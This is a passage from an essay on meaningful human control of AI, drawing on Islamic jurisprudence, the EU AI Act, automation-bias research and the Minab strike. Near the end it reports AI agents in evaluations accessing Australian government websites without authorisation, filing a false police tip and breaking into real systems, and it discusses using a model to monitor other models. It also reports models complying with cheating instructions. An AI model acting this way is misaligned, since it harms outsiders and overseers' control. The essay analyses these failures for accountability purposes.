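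The philosopher Peter Asaro, among the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the attack. But they doubt that following procedures is enough, because a commander would have to judge whether the weapon could obey the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could hijack it, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

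A system can also meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still be used for evil. If a commander knowingly sends out a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because she does not care which it kills, the weapon is under her control and she is guilty of what it does. Meaningful human control therefore makes it possible to identify who is responsible, but it does not make the decision good. The hunting rules in Islamic law have a similar structure. A dog that hunts for its master and not for itself roughly meets the tracking condition, and the hunter who trained and released it roughly meets the tracing condition. Jurists added separate rules about what the hunter may kill.

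### What European law requires of an overseer

People now use the term far beyond weapons, as Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. The European Union's AI Act does not use it, but the Act contains the most detailed legal version of the idea. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to do five things:

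- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to examine each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match could lead to them wrongly detaining someone.

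Article 14 covers half of the tracing condition. It requires the overseer to understand the system, but not to understand that others may hold them accountable for what it does.

It is also hard to tell whether a company has complied with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are cheap but may reveal little about whether oversight works, with experiments on real overseers, which are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. A checklist could confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course on automation bias.

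None of this binds companies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Most systems already on the market are exempt unless their makers change them significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

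### The Riyadh Charter

The nearest counterpart in the Muslim world is the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), which has 53 member states, launched it with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority in September 2024. It gives governments a common set of ethical principles for AI consistent with Islamic values.

The charter is not a treaty, and no court or regulator enforces it. A ministry that endorses it does not have to appoint an overseer, train one, or show that one could stop a system. The charter's value depends on whether governments turn its principles into national rules, as the Gulf states have begun to do for civil liability in their new codes. In principle, it could easily be combined with a provision like Article 14, since neither the Doha jurists nor the Fiqh Academy's six conditions for AI rule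 out a legal duty to supervise.

### The weapons talks

Governments have made less progress on weapons, where the idea of meaningful human control began. Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. All 128 parties had to agree, but they could not settle on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

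UN talks in Geneva on an autonomous weapons treaty broke down just before five in the morning on 21 November over Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also mentions opposition from the United States. Campaigners had counted 98 states in favour of a treaty by the middle of the week, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference instead told a group of experts to keep drafting until 2028 and to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

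Muslim-majority states have never had a common position on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban. By 2020 campaigners listed 30 governments that supported a ban, including Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine. They counted Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, among a dozen states that opposed negotiating a treaty. In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 for a resolution expressing concern about the weapons. Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Mali and Niger voted against. None of the seven countries that led the push for a treaty in 2026 has a Muslim majority.

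Jurists from these countries agree that a machine cannot bear responsibility, but this agreement has evidently not decided how their governments vote. A state's alliances and arms industry probably explain more of its votes. One can also accept the first three steps of the Islamic argument and still oppose a treaty, on the grounds that the commander answers for the weapon and existing law is enough.

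### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Rules about oversight assume that an attentive person will notice when a system goes wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this assumption in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by giving students a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

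People may defer to a machine even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although half had just seen it navigate poorly.

Rare errors are especially hard to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images like those from an airport baggage scanner. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

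This is a particular problem with accurate software. Suppose a clerk reads 100 loan refusals a day. If the software is wrong in two cases out of 100, she sees two errors a day and stays suspicious. If it improves to one error in 5,000, she sees one every ten weeks, and by then she has little reason to expect it. A forum post on the AI Act, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox and criticises Article 14 for not dealing with it. The improvement is still worth having, because far fewer wrong refusals get past her even if she stops reading altogether, but her review provides less and less of the protection.

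Some research is more encouraging, including the 2026 trials with pathologists and Pakistani judges. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits had recently made them wary. If so, reviewers can learn to watch for a particular fault after seeing the harm it causes.

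The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

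Human review therefore works best when the reviewer knows more about the task than the machine does, and such tasks are becoming fewer. This weakens the case for using review to improve accuracy. It does not affect the view that some decisions need a person to answer for them, but holding that view means accepting that the person will sometimes make the decision worse. The averages may also hide a benefit, since a reviewer who makes a few ordinary decisions worse could still prevent a disaster.

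### Delegating the blame

Experiments can test Kannike and Fahm's warning that algorithms make people morally complacent. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) ran one of the first, with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether another participant's pay would depend on the chooser's own answers or on a substitute's. The substitute was another person for some choosers and, for others, a program that performed exactly as well as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the chooser's earnings by up to four euros, depending on what had happened.

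After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received 0.85 euros on average, and those who had delegated to the program received 1.30. Delegating to another person made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines, but the experiment measured how leniently others treated them, not how guilty they felt.

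The result is also fragile. The 44-cent gap is only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not directly test whether it was larger for machines than for people. Participants did not seem to exploit it either. They delegated to the program 56 per cent of the time and to a person 46 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides much stronger evidence, from 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people watched a die roll and reported the number, earning more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported it themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy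 and profit, between 12 and 16 per cent asked for full honesty.

In other studies in the set, people instructed language models in ordinary words. They did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human helpers. But when the instructions called for outright cheating, the models complied far more often than the human helpers, who sometimes refused even though it cost them money. Adding a specific prohibition to the model's instructions reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

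This is the best support so far for the practical version of the missing premise, although the stakes were a few cents on a die roll, far lower than in a prison sentence or a loan. It suggests that the danger comes less from delegation itself than from vague instructions, which let people get a dishonest result without asking for one. Islamic ethics does not excuse such a person, because actions are judged by intentions, and someone who turns a dial towards profit, knowing what the machine will do, has intended the lie. Requiring managers to write down what a system may not do would be a practical safeguard, since most people in the study behaved honestly when they had to spell out the rule.

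### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also move in the other direction, onto the people who supervise a machine. Susienka calls these people "moral crumple zones", a term from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

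One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. Automation had given them few chances to practise this, and they stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

The experiments on delegation and Elish's cases are consistent if blame depends on how close a person is to the decision. A manager who bought the software is far from the accident and can blame the machine, while the reviewer who clicked "approve" is the last person to act on the decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe an employee who uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers have given her poor training and too little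 time to judge candidates herself. If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, she can truthfully answer that the ranking seemed the best method available, but this answer is worth little because she does not know that the software is unsuited to that job. They conclude that punishing her would not achieve accountability.

Explanations can spread the blame further, to the people being judged. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that software which explains its decisions can give these people a false sense of control. If a bank's program tells an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, a second refusal starts to look like the applicant's own fault.

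Qur'an 6:164 is a more direct objection to the crumple zone than to delegation. Al-Walid offered to carry other people's sins, but an organisation that appoints a reviewer to take the blame is trying to pass its sins to someone who never offered. If no one can take on another's burden willingly, no one can be made to carry it either. The managers are still accountable for the poor training, and the reviewer only for what she did herself.

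Another verse, 4:112, says that anyone who commits a wrong and then blames an innocent person for it is guilty of slander as well as the original sin. Commentators commonly connect it with a man in Medina who stole a coat of armour and left it with a Jewish neighbour so that the neighbour would be blamed. A company that blames its reviewer for a fault it knew about therefore adds to its own burden.

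Neither verse excuses a reviewer for her own wrongdoing. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber, whose software could not recognise pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and which had cut its staffing from two operators per car to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

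Under Qur'an 6:164, no one bears another's burden, so Vasquez answers for looking away. The engineers who knew about the software's limits and the managers who removed the second operator answer for those choices, and her conviction does not reduce their responsibility. A reviewer who certifies that she has checked a decision when she has not sins by lying, even if her employer made checking impossible. She does not bear her employer's burden, but the lie is her own, and she can avoid it by refusing to sign.

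### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The American military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Nobody has established publicly how much the software and the people using it each contributed to the strike.

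Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, which relied on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The last of these is a criticism of the people who relied on AI, although Erfan's headline puts the blame on AI itself.

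Those with a stake in the answer have said different things:

- David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This was his belief, and he was not speaking for the Pentagon.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
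- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose Claude model Maven reportedly used at the time, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He added that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).
- Iran's state broadcaster emphasises American knowledge. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) reports, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that the Americans knew within hours that they were responsible.

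These statements are compatible. A person may well have approved the strike, and may have relied on an old picture and a confident recommendation. In that case, the system failed the tracking condition because it responded to what the site had once been, and the person could not correct an error they had no means of seeing. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) called this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, in which a person still takes part.

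Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 26 November the Pentagon had still published nothing.

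The public therefore does not know who approved the target, how long they looked at it, whether they could see the date of the imagery, or whether anyone had warned them. If the officer knew the imagery was old and approved the strike anyway, much of the burden is theirs. If the screen showed a current-looking military site and the schedule allowed only a minute, then naming that officer as the human who made the final decision would put them in the crumple zone, because most of the burden would belong to whoever cut the staff, set the pace and left the old imagery in the system.

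## Reviewing every decision or answering for the whole system

If an officer did approve the Minab strike, a rule that a person must approve every strike would not have saved the school. Muslim writers who hold that nobody may hand a moral decision to a machine seldom say whether they want such a rule. They might mean that a qualified person must examine each decision before it takes effect (case-by-case oversight), or only that identified people must answer for a system and its results, whether or not they saw each decision (ultimate answerability).

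### The two readings

The argument for examining every decision starts from the idea that judging what someone is owed is a trust. Qur'an 4:58 tells believers to return trusts to their owners and, in the same sentence, to judge justly between people. A woman who applies for a pension is owed a decision about her own pension, even if the office gets most others right, so whoever decides must know her case. Verse 17:36 adds "do not follow what you have no knowledge of" and warns that God will question people about their hearing, sight and heart. On this reading, an official who sends out the software's refusal without reading it is to blame even if the refusal is correct.

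Early commentators mostly applied 17:36 to people who claim to have seen or heard what they did not. That covers a reviewer who certifies a file she never opened. It is less clear that the verse covers someone who relies openly on a well-tested system. Al-Razi pointed out that Muslims agree one may act without certainty in many matters, such as accepting testimony, following a mufti and treating the sick. People who buy meat in a Muslim market know something about the market but nothing about the particular animal, and they normally presume that the butcher slaughtered it properly.

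AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that anyone who uses an AI system's output must verify it (*tabayyun*). They reject "calibrated trust", which at first presumes that a source is reliable and adjusts when it errs. Their model is the early hadith scholars, who doubted every report until its transmitters had passed scrutiny. But those scholars vetted the transmitters as well as the reports, and once they had found a man truthful and accurate, they generally accepted what he passed on unless it clashed with better evidence. The same precedent therefore gives some support to testing a system thoroughly instead of checking each of its answers.

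The argument for ultimate answerability rests on the hadith of the shepherd. A shepherd chooses the pasture, keeps watch and goes after strays. If he does this properly, he has not failed in his duty when a sheep breaks its leg. Similarly, the head of a pension office answers for choosing the software, testing it, watching its results and correcting it. She has done wrong only if she neglected one of these duties. The comparison is weak because a shepherd can see his whole flock, while she may not see every decision the software makes.

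The two readings agree about a manager who bought untested software but disagree about one whose system works well. Suppose the pension office has tested its software for a year and found it more accurate than its own staff. On the strict reading, the office still does wrong every time it issues a refusal that nobody examines, even when the refusal is correct.

### Viziers and governors

Rulers have long had to rely on decisions they did not review. In a chapter published in English as *The Appointment of Wazirs (2/3)* (2014), al-Mawardi, the judge who listed seven conditions for being a judge, describes two ranks of minister, or vizier. A vizier of delegation governs by his own judgement, and may hear lawsuits, appoint judges and send out armies. A vizier of execution only passes on the ruler's orders and brings him news.

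According to al-Mawardi, the vizier of delegation must tell the ruler what he arranges and whom he appoints, so that he does not take over the ruler's position. The ruler must inspect the vizier's acts, endorse what is correct and curb what is not, because the community is still entrusted to him. This inspection comes after the vizier has acted, so al-Mawardi did not think the ruler had to examine each decision before it took effect, even one that settled a lawsuit.

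Al-Mawardi suggests that *wazir* may come from *wizr*, since a vizier takes up the king's heavy burdens. Qur'an 6:164 uses the same word for "burden", but here the burden is work. Al-Mawardi also offers two other derivations and says that none of the three would give a vizier absolute authority.

Supporters of case-by-case oversight have a good reply. Al-Mawardi let the vizier judge because the vizier met the conditions for a judge, so a qualified person examined each litigant's case, even if that person was not the ruler. Software is closer to a vizier of execution, who did not need to be free or learned because he made no decisions on his own. Al-Mawardi mainly required him to be honest, accurate and free of greed and grudges, and also experienced if he took part in decisions. An office that lets software decide lawsuits gives a deputy's powers to something closer to a messenger. This objection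 is weaker where the task gives nobody authority over anyone else, as in sorting scans by urgency.

Under this precedent, the person at the top must also know the work he delegates. In the preceding part of the chapter, which Alukah publishes, al-Mawardi discusses the fields in which a vizier will sometimes act himself and sometimes appoint others, and says that he "will not find capable representatives unless he himself is one of them". Similarly, a pension office with nobody left who can decide a pension would have trouble choosing good software, and more trouble noticing when it went wrong.

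Elsewhere al-Mawardi lists ten duties of a ruler, which appear in IslamQA's *Role of the khaleefah of the Muslims*. The ninth is to appoint honest people. The tenth is to supervise affairs himself and not leave them to others while he is busy with pleasure or even worship, since a man he trusts may betray him. Al-Mawardi cites God's command to David to judge with truth (38:26), and argues that God did not excuse David from supervising those to whom he delegated. He then quotes the hadith of the shepherd and extends the duty to everyone who has others in their care. So he takes the text that seems most favourable to ultimate answerability to require supervision as well.

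In one report, Umar holds himself to the same standard. He asked people whether he would have done his duty if he appointed the best man he knew to govern them and told him to be just. They said yes. Umar said no, not "until I see how he acts" (in the English version on Hadith Unlocked) and whether the man had followed his orders. The chain of transmitters goes back to the scholar Tawus, who by the usual dates was born after Umar died, so at least one link is missing. The report is still useful as evidence of what later Muslims thought a good ruler owed. By its standard, a manager who buys a respected product, tells the supplier to make it fair and never looks at the results has not done their duty.

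Al-Mawardi's rules were partly an ideal. By his time, the caliphs in Baghdad had lost most of their power to military dynasties and could hardly inspect a vizier backed by troops. Lav (2025), in *Impaired Foundations, Perduring Law*, argues that the Shafi'i legal tradition shaped al-Mawardi's concerns more than any concrete political project did. If so, the rules on delegation show what a jurist thought the law required, but they aren't evidence that such inspection kept deputies honest.

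### Inspecting a sample

Neither al-Mawardi nor the report about Umar mentions sampling. Al-Mawardi's text can be read as asking for a full account of what the vizier has done, followed by whatever inspection the ruler can manage. Umar could not have reviewed every act of a governor in Syria, several weeks' ride away, and seems to have relied on complaints and inquiries instead.

*The governor with four faults*, a popular account in The Fountain, describes the people of Hims complaining to Umar during the pilgrimage season about their governor, Sa'id ibn Amir. They say he starts work late, ignores them at night, stays indoors one day a week and sometimes seems to lose his senses. Umar questions him in front of them, and Sa'id explains that he starts late because he has no servants and a sick wife, so he has to bake the bread first. When people in Kufa complained about another governor, Umar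 sent men to ask about him in the city's mosques, according to a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection.

Both methods depend on people who know how the governor has treated them. An applicant wrongly refused by software may not know that software was involved or that the refusal was wrong, so complaints alone would miss many errors. Inspecting a sample of decisions finds errors that nobody has complained about.

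Commercial law contains a closer precedent for sampling. Under the Majalla, a buyer who has seen a sample of goods such as grain counts as having seen the whole lot, though he can back out if the rest turns out to be worse. He has to look at each item when the goods differ from one another, but he needs to see only one room of a house whose rooms are all alike.

By analogy, a sample is enough if the decisions are alike. Software is easier to sample than a governor who behaves better when he expects visitors, because it applies the same procedure to everyone. But the applicants differ. If the pension software handles ordinary careers correctly but mishandles people who worked abroad, a sample of two hundred might include only three of them. The office would first have to identify the groups that the software might treat differently, then sample each one separately.

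### Ten thousand decisions a day

An invented example shows the practical consequences of the two readings. Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewing every decision for three minutes would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers who see mostly correct decisions miss most of the errors, so suppose they catch 30 per cent. They would correct 60 decisions and let 140 wrong ones through.

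Suppose the same staff instead spend thirty minutes on each of the 1,000 riskiest cases, which contain 120 of the 200 errors. With more time, and with errors common enough to keep them alert, they might catch 80 per cent. They would then correct 96 errors, leaving 24 in the cases they read and 80 in the rest.

| Approach | Hours a day | Wrong decisions left | Cases a person has looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
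| No review | 0 | 200 | None |
| Three minutes on every case | 500 | 140 | 10,000 |
| Thirty minutes on 1,000 random cases | 500 | 184 | 1,000 |
| Thirty minutes on the 1,000 riskiest | 500 | 104 | 1,000 |
| Thirty minutes on every case | 5,000 | 40 | 10,000 |

Compared with a quick look at every case, concentrating on the riskiest 1,000 prevents 60 more errors a day among them but lets through 24 more among the other 9,000, which no person has judged. This saves a net 36 people a day from a wrong decision, but the 24 could say that someone would have caught the mistake if anyone had opened their file. The office can answer that it had to choose, and that otherwise it would have wronged more people. This is a reasonable answer from someone responsible for a flock, but none of the 24 has to find it satisfying, and supporters of the strict reading think that each of them had a claim to be heard.

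The three-minute review also falls short of the strict reading. A reviewer who gets through 160 files a day and misses most of the errors does not know those cases in the sense of 17:36. If the verse forbids deciding without knowledge, it probably forbids deciding after a glance. The strict reading therefore requires something like the last row, with ten times the staff. Alternatively, the office could make fewer decisions, for example by paying small claims automatically and keeping human judgement for refusals. This would mean paying a few people who are not entitled, but it would not deny anyone their rights.

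The result depends on how well the office can rank cases by risk. The careful review beats the quick one only if the 1,000 cases contain more than 75 of the errors. If the software that made the decisions also ranks them, it may rate its worst mistakes as safe. A random sample can help reveal this, though it is a poor way to correct errors. If reviewers also read 100 of the other 9,000 cases each day, which would take another 50 hours, they would find about 21 errors in a month, enough to notice if, for instance, most involved people who had worked abroad.

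An office that concentrates on risky cases should also let anyone ask for a person to examine their case. Umar's governors had to face the people who complained about them, and a right to review gives the 24 a way to get their files opened. Some of them will be too ill, frightened or busy to use that right, so it would reduce the harm without removing it.

### Sorting decisions by kind

Many people would prefer a middle view, in which the amount of human review depends on the kind of decision. AbuTaleb and colleagues take this approach to religious questions. They forbid software to issue fatwas, but where it only teaches settled rulings, they ask institutions to set up committees of scholars and technical experts to evaluate each tool before use, monitor it for bias and approve any update. This approach could be extended to other fields.

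| Kind of decision | What a person would have to do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Examine each case and reach a view on it | Refusing a pension can cost someone more than losing a small lawsuit |
| Fatwas | Answer each personal question, while software relays settled rulings | Choosing which ruling to relay already takes judgement |
| Killing in war | Decide on each attack | Most jurists let armies bombard a fortress with stones that nobody aimed at individuals |
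| Treatment | Assess advice before acting on it, while tested software may screen alone | Where there are no doctors, the rule can leave patients with nothing |
| Routine administration | Test the system, sample its decisions and hear complaints | A decision that is routine for the office may not be for the applicant |

Sorting decisions by kind matches much of classical law on judges, muftis and physicians, and it directs limited attention to the decisions where people most want it. Its main problem is that no single principle produces this list. If the principle is authority over other people, as al-Mawardi's remarks about slaves suggest, a fatwa needs less examination than a pension refusal, because nobody has to obey a fatwa. But a fatwa needs more examination if the principle is that someone must take personal responsibility for the answer.

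Sorting decisions by whether the duty is collective or individual would put verdicts in the lenient group, because settling disputes is a collective duty. In the case for robot judges that Masoudian and colleagues describe, collective duties serve the needs of society, while individual duties serve each person's moral growth. A defender of sorting who relied on this distinction would have to let machines judge lawsuits and forbid them only acts like prayer.

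Whether a mistake can be put right is probably a better principle. Al-Mawardi let the ruler reverse a vizier's choice of governor or his war plans, but not a verdict the vizier had properly carried out or the return of property to its rightful owner. When an act can't be undone, reviewing it afterwards protects only the next person, so the review has to come first. This principle would require review beforehand for killing, amputation and most verdicts, and leave many administrative decisions to sampling and appeal. Some cases would still be hard. For example, a pension office can correct a refusal after a year, but by then the applicant may have lost her flat.

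Someone also has to sort routine cases from the rest. If software decides that a request for a travel ban is routine, it has decided that no person will look at it. China's courts avoid part of this problem because the kind of case determines only who writes the draft. Masoudian and colleagues report that AI drafts preliminary judgments there in traffic cases and small claims, but that a judge must review and approve each one. Reforms that began in 2014 also made Chinese judges responsible for their decisions for life, which gives them a reason to read the drafts carefully but no more time to do it.

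### Answering for what one does not know

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents did something to outsiders, and the company did not tell the outsiders for months. These incidents raise a problem for the view that ultimate answerability is enough.

During internal training and evaluation in June, OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites without authorisation, including a service that reports statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian authorities in September through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Emails and texts later showed delays and worries in Canberra too (Information Age, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's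 Medicare breach*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have responded better.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

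Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such behaviour into four categories. One is submitting sensitive forms on real websites when the model should not have. The report says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and that Anthropic notified every government agency involved.

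The months of delay in the Australian case should be judged in two parts. Between June and August, OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened. By the ordinary rules about honest error, nobody sins by failing to report what they don't know, but the people in charge may have sinned by not looking. Umar did not think his duty done until he had examined the governor's work, so by his standard OpenAI should be judged on what a careful company would have checked in June. By August it knew, but it did not give notice until September. Whatever the reason for that delay, it was not the unpredictability of machines, and a company that learns it has entered someone's property owes them prompt notice.

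Finding an AI system's serious failures in its records can be difficult, as Anthropic learned from four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which dated from January. Staff came across that one in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

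Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at three minutes each would have taken 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working for a year. So nobody could have examined every act, even afterwards, and Anthropic used a Claude model to inspect the work of Claude models. Al-Mawardi's ruler was supposed to inspect the vizier himself because the vizier might betray him. A model that shares the faults of the one it is checking might overlook them. People can reduce that risk by planting known incidents among the transcripts to see whether the model finds them, and by reading a sample of the transcripts it cleared. The fourth incident suggests that having outsiders ask for the records also helps.

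A company can owe compensation for its agents' acts before it knows about them, as the sleeping guest owes for the jar. But it cannot explain, apologise for or put right an act it hasn't discovered. The people of Hims could complain to Umar because they had seen that Sa'id came late, whereas the Philadelphia police had no way of telling that a company's software had written one of their tips. So if ultimate answerability is to mean anything to the people affected, it has to include finding out what a system did and telling them. In ordinary cases, such as a wrong refusal, the applicant gets a letter they can question, but nobody gets one when an AI agent breaks in somewhere or invents a tip.

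The false tip is also a counterexample to sorting decisions by the kind of task. Making up example tasks on web pages is very routine work, and no sensible scheme would have assigned it a qualified reviewer. But the agent then gave the police false information about a killing, which is far from routine. People who sort by kind would have to classify each action as the agent takes it, not just the job they gave it.

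Case-by-case oversight would have worked well at that point. If the agent had needed a person's approval before submitting any form to an outside organisation, a reviewer with no legal training could have seen within seconds that a test program should not be reporting a murder. Unlike someone judging 160 benefit claims a day, the reviewer would have faced an obvious error, and a test that only simulates filling in forms would have lost little by waiting. But if the agent had needed approval for every web page it opened, the reviewer would soon have been clicking "yes" without reading.

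A company can also prevent such acts without having anyone review each decision. After these cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This kind of limit satisfies the strict reading because no machine makes a decision about an outsider, and it satisfies the other because the people in charge have guarded against a harm they could foresee. But it suits tests better than products, since an agent that books hotels needs internet access to do its job.

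Australia's response to the June breach concentrates on disclosure. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and to require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had nothing to report for the two months until it discovered the breach in August, and a company that searched its records less thoroughly would have had nothing to report for even longer. A duty to disclose therefore gives companies a reason not to look for breaches, unless the regulator also requires them to search and checks how well they do it.
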